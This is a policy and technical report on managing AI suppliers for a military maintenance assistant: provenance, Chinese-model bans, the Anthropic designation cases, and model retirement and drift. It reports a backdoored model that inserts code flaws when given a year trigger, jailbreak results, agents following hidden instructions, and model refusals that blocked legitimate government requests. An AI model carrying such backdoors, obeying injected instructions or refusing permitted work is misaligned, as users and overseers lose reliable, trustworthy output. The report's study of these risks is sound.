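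An engineer who has both models' weights can often detect fine-tuning by comparing them. Distillation is harder to prove because the two models may have no weights in common. It has also happened in both directions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, cites federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models. Some Chinese models may therefore have learned part of their behaviour from American ones.

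Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, according to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026). The American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* reports that most of the popular open models created in 2025 came from China or were derived from Chinese models. A contractor who picks a well-reviewed model with an American company's name on it could be picking a Qwen derivative without knowing it.

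### A bill of materials for models

An AI bill of materials would extend the component list to cover a model's parents, training data, test results and known limits. The format is the easy part because CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used SBOM standards, already have fields for models and datasets. The table shows what an entry might contain for each of the assistant's models.

| Field | Contractor's fault predictor | Rented language model |
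|---|---|---|
| Version | 2.3, trained in March | Product name given; exact version probably blank |
| Parent model | None | Probably blank |
| Training data | Ten years of the base's sensor records, without 30 buildings kept for testing | Probably blank, or a general description |
| Other models' answers used in training | None | Probably blank |
| File hash | Signed by the contractor | Probably blank, because the base never receives the file |
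| Test results | Finds 80% of failing pumps; 40% of its flags are right | Scores on public benchmarks |
| Known limits | No records from the new chillers | General warning that answers may be wrong |
| Terms of use | The base's contract | The supplier's standard terms |

The contractor can complete the whole entry for the predictor because it did the training. The language model's supplier would probably leave most of the important fields empty, since it may consider its data and methods trade secrets, and a list of the data could invite copyright claims. An entry with five blanks is still useful because it shows the authorising official which questions remain unanswered. The base can then use the contract to request the most useful answers, starting with the model's exact version.

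The department doesn't yet require such an entry for every model in a product. Paragraph 3.6 requires a record of the tool that wrote the login patch but, read literally, not of the fault predictor. The stated purpose is to trace "AI-driven components", so an official could reasonably ask for a record of both.

The assessment framework that Congress ordered in section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act may offer another route. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) lists development documentation among the subjects the framework must cover. The framework isn't due until June 2027, and the department then has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. These are defined as systems with at least 500 users a year, so one used by a dozen planners at a single base would fall far below the threshold.

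### What American law bans

Suppose the contractor offers to replace the rented model with an open-weight one on the base's own server. The base would have the file, so it could fill in the hash and version. But the best candidate is a fine-tuned version of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Two accounts of the fiscal 2026 act differ on which AI it bans from defence systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a prohibition on systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The law firm Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* identifies the main target as DeepSeek and its parent company, High Flyer.

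*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, as reproduced in AGORA, gave the secretary of defense 30 days to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or High Flyer, or by firms that High Flyer funds or in which it holds at least 20%. Contractors may not use that AI in performing a defence contract. For other companies based in China or on certain government lists, the secretary only had to consider issuing guidance to remove models that pose a risk to national security. Contractors must also follow any such guidance. The secretary can waive either prohibition case by case, for example for research, security testing or mission-critical work.

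Alibaba is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) reports that the list had grown to 188 firms and that the Pentagon would stop contracting directly with them on 30 June. Alibaba denied military ties and threatened to sue. The ban doesn't obviously stop an American contractor from using Alibaba's Qwen, because downloading it doesn't require a contract with Alibaba. The food delivery company DoorDash and the rental platform Airbnb both use Chinese models and told congressional investigators that they had paid the developers nothing, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

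The department may have gone further than the statute required. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that the department has barred Chinese models from government systems for employees and contractors. The programme manager should ask for the current guidance before the contractor does any work on Qwen. Even if no ban applies, the authorising official could refuse the model because of foreign influence.

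The same act also bars DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek. SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order includes outside products "developed using DeepSeek". That wording could cover a program that contains no model but whose author once used DeepSeek to write a routine. No scanner could find such a program, so agencies will have to rely on what suppliers tell them.

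### Three claims about Chinese models

The two House committees published their joint report on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including an AI bill of materials, a standard for model provenance, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on using them in federal contract work.

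The argument for such a bar combines several claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that a Chinese model might contain hidden malicious behaviour, such as a backdoor that makes it write bad orders when a record mentions a particular squadron. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024, and ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour. The House Homeland Security Committee finds that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The same limits on testing would apply to an American model from a supplier nobody trusted. The committees have a classified annex, so they may know of evidence that the public doesn't.

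The nearest public evidence comes from the security company CrowdStrike. It reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote seriously flawed code 19% of the time on ordinary requests and 27% of the time when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. It should worry any buyer that an irrelevant political word changed the quality of the code, but CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental effect of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line rather than a planned attack.

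The evidence is much stronger for *weak safeguards*. NIST (2025) tested DeepSeek's most secure model with a common jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's refusals. The model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This weakness matters more to a company running a public chatbot than to the base, whose planners have no reason to ask for anything malicious.

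CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports a result more relevant to the assistant. Agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. NIST's evaluation included the same figure, so both probably report a single measurement. If a hidden instruction in a repair note fooled an American model once in 200 attempts, at that ratio it would fool DeepSeek 12 times in 200, which would give the base even more reason to limit the assistant to saving drafts. But DeepSeek is already illegal on the base's systems, and the figure doesn't show how Qwen would do. Help Net Security reports that Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's programming model, did worst in a separate set of security tests and is already part of several popular programming tools.

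NIST also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. This would matter a great deal if a model were summarizing Asian politics, but hardly at all if it were ordering a bearing.

The claim of *strategic dependence* would hold even if every Chinese model were honest and secure. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model in a larger system would take six months. The House committees report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says it is uncertain whether the developers' business strategies will last, so the free releases could also stop because they lose money. If access ended, the base would lose future versions, but nobody could take back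 the model it had already downloaded, which would still draft orders exactly as before.

Some of the committees' most alarming examples are irrelevant to any of these claims: an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu that can build complete cyberattacks, and intruders who used a DeepSeek-powered tool against South Korean banks. These are good reasons to repair the base's network quickly, but refusing to run a Chinese model would not help, because attackers could still use one.

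### The case for weights that a buyer can hold

*DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) reports that one reason for the ban is that DeepSeek sends data to servers in China. That risk comes mainly from using a developer's own app or online service. Airbnb runs its customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the House committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk. The base could go further and block the model's server from making any outside connection.

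The supplier can replace the base's rented model without touching the contractor's code. Open weights would also solve this problem, because a downloaded model changes only when the base installs another file. The 299 graded drafts would remain evidence about the model as long as its hash stayed the same, although the base's equipment and records could still change. Testers could run the model as often as they liked, retrain copies to see what happens, and examine its internal calculations, which a rented service normally doesn't allow. If the supplier went bankrupt or the government excluded it, the model would still run.

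Holding the file also has drawbacks. The base would have to buy suitable servers and find people to run them. A frozen model doesn't include the supplier's later improvements, such as better resistance to hidden instructions. Nobody can yet inspect a model's billions of numbers and establish that they contain no backdoor, which matters most when the buyer distrusts the supplier.

Other open-weight models share these advantages, and American companies, including OpenAI and Google, publish them too. The House committees found that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could compete at the price and performance the market wants. That may well be true for a company like Airbnb, which handles 250,000 support cases a day. Drafting 400 work orders from existing records is easier, and a somewhat weaker model might do it perfectly well. The base should therefore run its own test on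 an American open-weight model first. If the model passes, choosing Qwen would add a risk that nobody can test for, with almost no benefit to the base. The contractor would still have to name the American model's parent, in case it is Qwen.

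## When the supplier itself is judged a risk

The department can still refuse to use a supplier whose model has no Chinese parent. In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, formally declared the American company Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic and the department had disagreed about what the military could use Claude for, and two courts have since given different answers on whether Hegseth could respond this way.

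### Four kinds of supplier risk

The base could worry about the company behind its language model for four reasons, and a precaution against one may do nothing about the others:

- *Sabotage*: the supplier, or somebody who works there, secretly makes the model do harm, for example by leaving one squadron's fire pumps out of the morning's drafts. The base can test each version and limit what the assistant can do.
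- *Foreign control*: a government orders an otherwise honest supplier to hand over data or change the model. The buyer has to find out who owns the company and which country's laws it must obey, as with the Chinese models.
- *Interruption of service*: the supplier goes bankrupt, withdraws the model or loses permission to sell it. The base needs a substitute that it has already tested.
- *Disagreement over permitted use*: the supplier openly forbids something the base wants to do. Suppose the security forces want the model to work out from the hangar-door sensors who was where at night, but the supplier's terms ban tracking people. The base can negotiate, accept the limit or buy another model.

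A supplier can limit how its model is used by contract, by training the model to refuse certain requests, or both. If a military base ignores a contractual limit, the model still works, though the supplier may end the contract. A trained refusal stops the work, but it can also block legitimate requests that resemble forbidden ones.

The Anthropic dispute began as a disagreement over permitted use. The courts then had to decide whether the department could legally treat such a disagreement as a supply chain risk, a term Congress defined in statutes that also cover sabotage.

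### From a contract to a designation

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 Claude was authorised for impact levels 4 and 5. A month later the CDAO awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

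Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. The two uses they prohibited were mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets by itself.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked for terms permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but not those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

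The department held that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier shouldn't add its own limits. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

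Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the department makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. But Anthropic believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

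On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the department's terms. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

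Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on two statutes. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close". They did not reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress had set a different route for challenging each kind of designation.

### What the two statutes require and allow

Section 3252 of title 10, which covers the armed forces, comes from legislation Congress passed in 2010. Section 4713 of title 41, which covers public contracts, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out the terms of the 2018 act, and the California order sets out those of section 3252.

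| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the secretary must find in writing | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
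| Warning to the supplier | None in the statute | Notice and a chance to respond, which an urgent national security need can delay |
| What the secretary may do | Exclude the supplier from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems | Bar contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |

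Section 3252 also requires the secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they would not work. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. A contractor could therefore keep using Claude for payroll.

### The California ruling

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation under section 3252. She read the section as applying to covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and not to a supplier's open insistence on contract terms.

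Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the department has installed it, and cannot see what users type. To replace a model, the company has to train a new one, which the department and its contractors test before using.

Michael told the court in mid-March that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. A second declaration a week later omitted that claim and covered only the risk from updates. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version of Claude. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the record gave no specific reason to expect it of Anthropic.

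She also found faults in the procedure. Hegseth didn't discuss less intrusive measures in his letters to Congress. The department's rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Michael said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation.

Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for protected speech, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. Michael's memo had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, but Lin found that it had not proved this. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling leaves the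 department free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

### The appeals court ruling

On 25 September, in case No. 26-1049, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The majority gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority's definition, which was to skilfully arrange, operate or control something. Under this definition, a supplier can manipulate a product with good intentions. Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain things, so it controls how the product works and may deny the department a function it wants. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority saying the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does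 it".

Anthropic said it had no remote switch. The majority answered that the company still influences the software by training each new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions for ever. Lin had considered this influence over future versions but found no sign that Anthropic would use it for sabotage. Under the majority's reading of the 2018 act, the department didn't have to show that Anthropic would do so.

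The judges also relied on two kinds of past problems. One was that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and noted that the agency was using the commercial model, not the version for national security customers.

The other problem concerned the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Media reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the use of its technology in the operation. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. In the California case, nobody disputed that Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to the use.

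At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That worry applies to every large language model, and government lawyers in California conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than others. The written opinion adds grounds specific to Anthropic, namely its restrictions, the past refusals and the argument over the operation.

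Anthropic argued that the department should have tried a less drastic measure and given notice first. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every main contractor. The majority also treated any fault in the notice as harmless, because the department sent its reasons on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to change the decision.

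The two courts' readings of "supply chain risk" can both be right, since the statutes use different words. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Their findings about speech are much harder to reconcile. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces an extract in which the majority points out that Anthropic had advocated limits on AI for years while the department kept giving it work. The department acted only when the company refused the contract term, so the majority reasoned that the refusal must have been the cause. Lin used the same kind of argument to reach the opposite result, noting that the restrictions had been in force for two years without complaint and that the department acted only after the dispute became public.

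Neither history settles the question alone, because Amodei's public statement on February 26 was also Anthropic's refusal. The result therefore depends heavily on how a judge interprets Hegseth's and Michael's words, and on which side has to prove what would have happened if the company had refused in private.

### The dissent and the argument over open restrictions

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the wording of the 2018 act, and so did not reach the free speech question. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it. Because the list begins with sabotage and malicious functions, she reasoned that it covers subversive acts carried out by deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

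CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, makes a commercial version of this argument. In its article, Burke Kappler says the ruling treats transparent licence terms as hostile acts and turns a protection against foreign espionage into a means of coercing suppliers. A company considering defence work can't easily know which of its terms an official will later call a risk. CCIA filed a brief for Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so it is not a neutral observer.

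Joel Thayer had already answered this kind of criticism in August in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), which objects to Lin's decision. Thayer filed a brief on the government's side and writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he worries about the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical tool keeps control over lawful military uses of it. A unit that has planned around a model faces the same problem if the model refuses halfway through, whatever the engineers who trained it intended.

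Thayer's point explains why a buyer might avoid a product with built-in restrictions. CCIA can accept that and still object to the method, because a department that dislikes a supplier's terms can stop buying from it without calling it a security risk. The remaining question is whether ordinary purchasing rules would have been enough. The majority thought that under those rules the department would have had to check contractors' use of Claude one by one. Lin noted that existing rules restrict subcontracts with companies the government has excluded, and that nobody had explained why those rules weren't enough.

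The majority's reading could also apply well beyond Anthropic, since other developers train their models to refuse some requests too. The majority left elected and appointed officials to judge which restrictions are dangerous, concluding that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The ruling will reassure people who trust officials to use that discretion carefully, but Henderson and CCIA worry about what happens if officials don't.

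### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in the petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words described the threats it had in mind.

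The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the full court is willing to reverse such rulings, but not how often it refuses requests to review them. The government has also appealed Lin's preliminary order of March, and the appeals court in California had paused that case to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

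For now, only the exclusion under the 2018 act stands, because Lin set aside the designation under section 3252. It is therefore unclear whether the base's contractor has a problem if a programmer used Claude to write the login patch. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers said before Lin set the designation aside that it wouldn't stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. But they were describing only the designation, and the exclusion may reach further.

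In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Stopping entirely would be the simplest way to comply, but the law does not require it for work unconnected with the government. A contractor could instead ask the contracting officer for a written answer about its coding tools. The contractor can quickly identify the affected code, because paragraph 3.6 already requires a record of which model wrote each part.

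### What it took to replace Claude

In the first week of March the department's CIO ordered Anthropic's products removed from all its systems within 180 days, or by the start of September. Lin's preliminary order of 26 March allowed the department to move to other suppliers, and on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act, so the removal continued during the lawsuits.

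On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. By his account, the department had slightly overrun its own deadline. The 90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to systems, users or computing. Teams usually move the easy systems first, so the last 10% could take more than 10% of the total work.

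Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the department's dispute with Anthropic. He gave the example of a supplier that falls behind its competitors, leaving troops with an inferior tool.

Suppliers and contractors bore some of the cost. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration, and trade associations told the California court that their members had to re-engineer products to keep defence contracts. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a conflict.

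### When the government interrupts supply

The department made agreements with eight companies in May 2026 to provide AI for its classified networks. Having that many suppliers should prevent a repeat of its dependence on Claude, but the companies may not all provide independent models, because one company can host or build on another's model.

A government order can stop a supplier from serving its customers even when it is willing and able to do so. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Pentagon was already phasing out its use of Anthropic's models by then, but a similar order could affect any supplier it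 now depends on.

If the assistant's model were unavailable for those 19 days, planners would have to write 400 orders a day by hand. Assuming each draft normally saves a planner five minutes, that would take 33 extra hours a day, or about four more people. The assistant's low rating for availability assumed a one-day outage. That rating looks doubtful for an outage of nearly three weeks, especially if the squadron has moved its spare planners to other jobs.

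### What a second supplier fixes

A second supplier helps most with interruptions. If each of two services is unavailable on 2% of days and their failures are independent, the base would lose both on 0.04% of days. That is about one day without a model every seven years, compared with about seven days a year with a single supplier. The failures won't be independent if both models run in the same data centre, or if a government order covers every model above a certain capability.

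It also improves the base's position in a dispute over permitted use, because the base can take its work elsewhere. Hegseth made this point to Amodei in February, saying the department had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. A choice of suppliers is less useful if they all impose the same restriction.

Using a second supplier could increase a base's exposure to sabotage and foreign control, because the base would have to vet two companies instead of one, and either could send it a compromised model. The base could give both models the same record and compare their drafts, which might expose a fault that only one of them has. But that would send its sensitive records to two suppliers every day.

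Each additional model requires more testing. The 299-draft test takes about 50 hours to grade. If each supplier releases four versions a year, grading the tests takes 200 hours a year for one supplier, 400 for two and 1,600 for eight. The base can reuse its test cases and its definition of failure, and the label check works the same way with any model. But the base needs a new set of planted bad drafts for each model, and somebody must repeat the hidden-instruction attacks and check the new connection.

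For one base, a main model and one substitute are probably enough. The substitute's approval and connection have to be in place beforehand, because a signed contract alone wouldn't let the base keep drafting orders on the day the main model stops. The base could send the substitute 5% of live flags, or 20 a day, so that planners learn what mistakes it makes. At that rate, it would produce enough drafts for the full test in 15 days.

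## Contracts and maintenance over long service lives

A tested substitute would get the base through an outage, but the base will also have to replace its main model repeatedly, because military equipment can outlast AI models by decades. A commercial language model usually lasts one to two and a half years. The Air Force received its last B-52 bomber in 1962 and plans to fly the type into the 2050s. The Minuteman III missile entered service in 1970 with a planned life of ten years, and crews still keep it on alert.

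### When suppliers retire their models

Retiring a model means switching it off, so programs that still call it get an error message. Anthropic retires models because of the cost and complexity of keeping them available, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The policies of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic (*Model deprecations*) give customers different amounts of warning. Google's dates below are from May 2026, and those for Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud for American government customers, are from June.

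| Service | Warning before retirement | Example | Time from release to retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for most models | GPT-5 | 16 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 months |
| Google | Date announced after the next version comes out | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 months |
| Azure Government | Date set at launch, with a reminder 60 days before | GPT-5.1 | 18 months |

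The department has been removing Anthropic's models, but their release and retirement dates still show what is normal in the industry. Older models from Anthropic and OpenAI lasted longer. Claude 3 Opus ran for 22 months, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o will have run for 29 months when it shuts down in January 2027.

A published retirement policy is a weaker commitment than a contract. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. Yet on 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4.1 would retire on 14 January 2027, three months later. In June, Microsoft had listed the same model as available in Azure Government until October 2027, so a model's retirement date depends on who hosts it as well as who made it.

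If the contractor had fine-tuned a rented OpenAI model on the base's repair notes, the customised version would also become unavailable when the underlying model was withdrawn.

### Thirteen replacements in 20 years

Suppose the base keeps the assistant for 20 years and replaces its language model every 18 months, which makes 13 replacements. If each new model has to complete 2,995 drafts without a failure, the number needed to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, the base has to grade about 39,000 drafts. At ten minutes per draft, that takes about 6,500 hours, or nearly four years for one person. If each model lasts only 14 months, the base needs 17 replacements and has to grade about 51,000 drafts.

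Some good models will fail the test. Even if all 13 have a true failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the rate the test allows, the chance that they all pass at the first attempt is about 2%. The base should therefore expect three or four failed tests over the 20 years, and decide beforehand what happens after one.

A base that relies on planners and the label check could use the 299-draft test instead. Thirteen of those tests would take about 650 hours. Some cases in either test will go out of date, and after ten years, a set that nobody has updated will include boilers that the base has scrapped.

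### How an unchanged system gets worse

The assistant can get worse between replacements even if nobody touches its code.

A fault predictor's inputs can drift. If a vibration sensor loses 2% of its sensitivity each year, after ten years it records only about 82% of the true value (0.98¹⁰), so a pump vibrating at 8 millimetres a second appears to vibrate at 6.5. The predictor, which was trained on data from new sensors, may classify that reading as healthy. The fixed alarm that should catch the predictor's mistakes uses the same sensor, so it could miss the fault too. Checking the sensor against a hand-held instrument would reveal the drift.

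Procedures change as well. If the base starts requiring planners to tell the fire department before any sprinkler shutdown, a draft that was correct under the old procedure becomes incomplete, even though the readings and the model have not changed.

The software around the model also loses support. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's programming interface removed three settings that control how varied a model's answers are, and it returns an error if a program uses one. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tools for shutdown on 30 November. A contractor that kept the base's test cases only in those tools would have had to move them before testing another model. The base should keep its test cases in ordinary files on its own server.

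The supplier can change a hosted model. Google offers model names that always point to the latest stable version, so a program that uses one of these names switches models whenever Google releases a new stable version. Microsoft automatically upgrades many deployments in Azure Government when their model retires, if a suitable replacement is available. It doesn't upgrade deployments with reserved capacity, which stop working unless the customer moves them. The contractor should specify an exact model version so that the base can at least choose when to switch before that version retires.

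A summary of Microsoft's migration advice on news.baeke.info (2026) warns that after a switch, the new model may drop fields from its output without causing a crash. Suppose each draft has a field for whether the technician must lock the power off, and the new model sometimes omits it. If the joining code reads a missing field as "no", the technician could open a pump that might start. A simple check that rejects any draft with a missing field would prevent this.

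### Detecting drift

The Department of War's instruction 8430.01 leaves organisations to choose how they monitor an AI tool in operation. The cheapest way is to measure its inputs, because nobody has to grade anything. One common choice is the population stability index, which compares the share of cases in each category when the base tested the assistant (e) with the share now (a), and adds up the results:

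PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose that pumps produced 50% of flags during the test, chillers 30% and hangar doors 20%. A year later the shares are 30%, 40% and 30%. The index is 0.102 + 0.029 + 0.041, or about 0.17. By a rule of thumb from bank lending, a value under 0.1 means little change and one over 0.25 means a large change. This value falls between the two, so the base should investigate, perhaps by grading some extra chiller and door drafts. The index doesn't measure whether the drafts have become worse, and it would stay at zero after the new fire department rule.

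Planners' rejections measure more directly what the base wants to know. Suppose planners normally reject 4% of 400 daily drafts, or 16. If the drafts are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about four, so the base could set an alarm at 28 rejections, three standard deviations above normal. The alarm will go off on most days if the rate jumps to 9%, but only about one day in 20 if it rises only to 5%. A monthly count is better at catching slow decline. Over 20 working days, planners would normally reject 320 drafts, and an alarm at 373 would usually catch a rise to 5%, which produces about 400 rejections.

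Rejections count only the mistakes that planners notice, so the base still needs its planted bad drafts.

When the fault predictor flags a pump, a technician often opens it a few days later and sees whether the bearing is worn. Those visits show how many flags are right but not how many failing pumps the predictor misses. The base learns about those from breakdowns and routine inspections. If it cancels the inspections to save money because the predictor seems to work, it loses much of the evidence that the predictor works.

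Successful predictions also make retraining harder. When technicians repair pumps that the model flags early, the records contain fewer examples of what happens just before a breakdown. The contractor should therefore record what technicians find inside each pump as well as whether the pump failed.

### Regression tests and rollback

When the base reruns old cases on a new model, which testers call a regression test, someone has to read the list of new failures as well as the average score before the base switches. Suppose the old model fails 12 of 1,000 cases and the new one fails eight. The new model has the better average, but six of its eight failures could be sprinkler-pump cases that the old model got right.

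If a bad model passes testing, the base needs to roll back to the previous one. The Department of War's instruction requires teams to validate rollback and recovery, but a team can return to a hosted model only while the supplier still runs it. In Azure Government, Microsoft aims to make a replacement available for testing about 30 days before the old model retires. If a problem appears six weeks after the replacement becomes available, the old model is already gone, so the team has to fix the problem in the new model's instructions or in the code that connects it to other software.

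The contractor should save each model's prompts, settings and integration code as a set. Otherwise, the base might restore the old model but send it instructions written for the new one.

### Working without a connection

Suppose a digger cuts the base's network cable and the connection is down for three days. The fault predictor keeps working because it runs on the local server, but the base can't reach the language model. The simplest fallback is a work order that shows only the sensor reading and leaves the planner to fill in the rest. A small language model on the local server could do more, but the base would have to test it like any other model.

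At 400 flags a day, 1,200 would be waiting when the connection returned after three days, and many would be for pumps that technicians had already repaired. The assistant should get a fresh reading before it drafts an order from an old flag.

Ships and forward units may be offline for long periods and therefore run different versions of the same tool for months. Test results have to name the version tested, so that nobody uses the new version's score to justify trusting the old one.

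### Three ways to maintain the assistant

The base could *freeze* an open-weight model on its own server, *follow* one supplier's updates, or *build for replacement*, with a standard connection that accepts models from several suppliers. The costs below are illustrative and rest on these assumptions:

- The base keeps the assistant for 20 years, and a rented model lasts 18 months.
- A full test has 2,995 drafts and takes 500 hours to grade by hand.
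- Fitting a new model to the joining code takes 80 hours, or 20 with a standard connection.
- Running a model server takes an administrator 400 hours a year. The base replaces the server every five years, and runs a full test each time because its equipment and procedures have changed.
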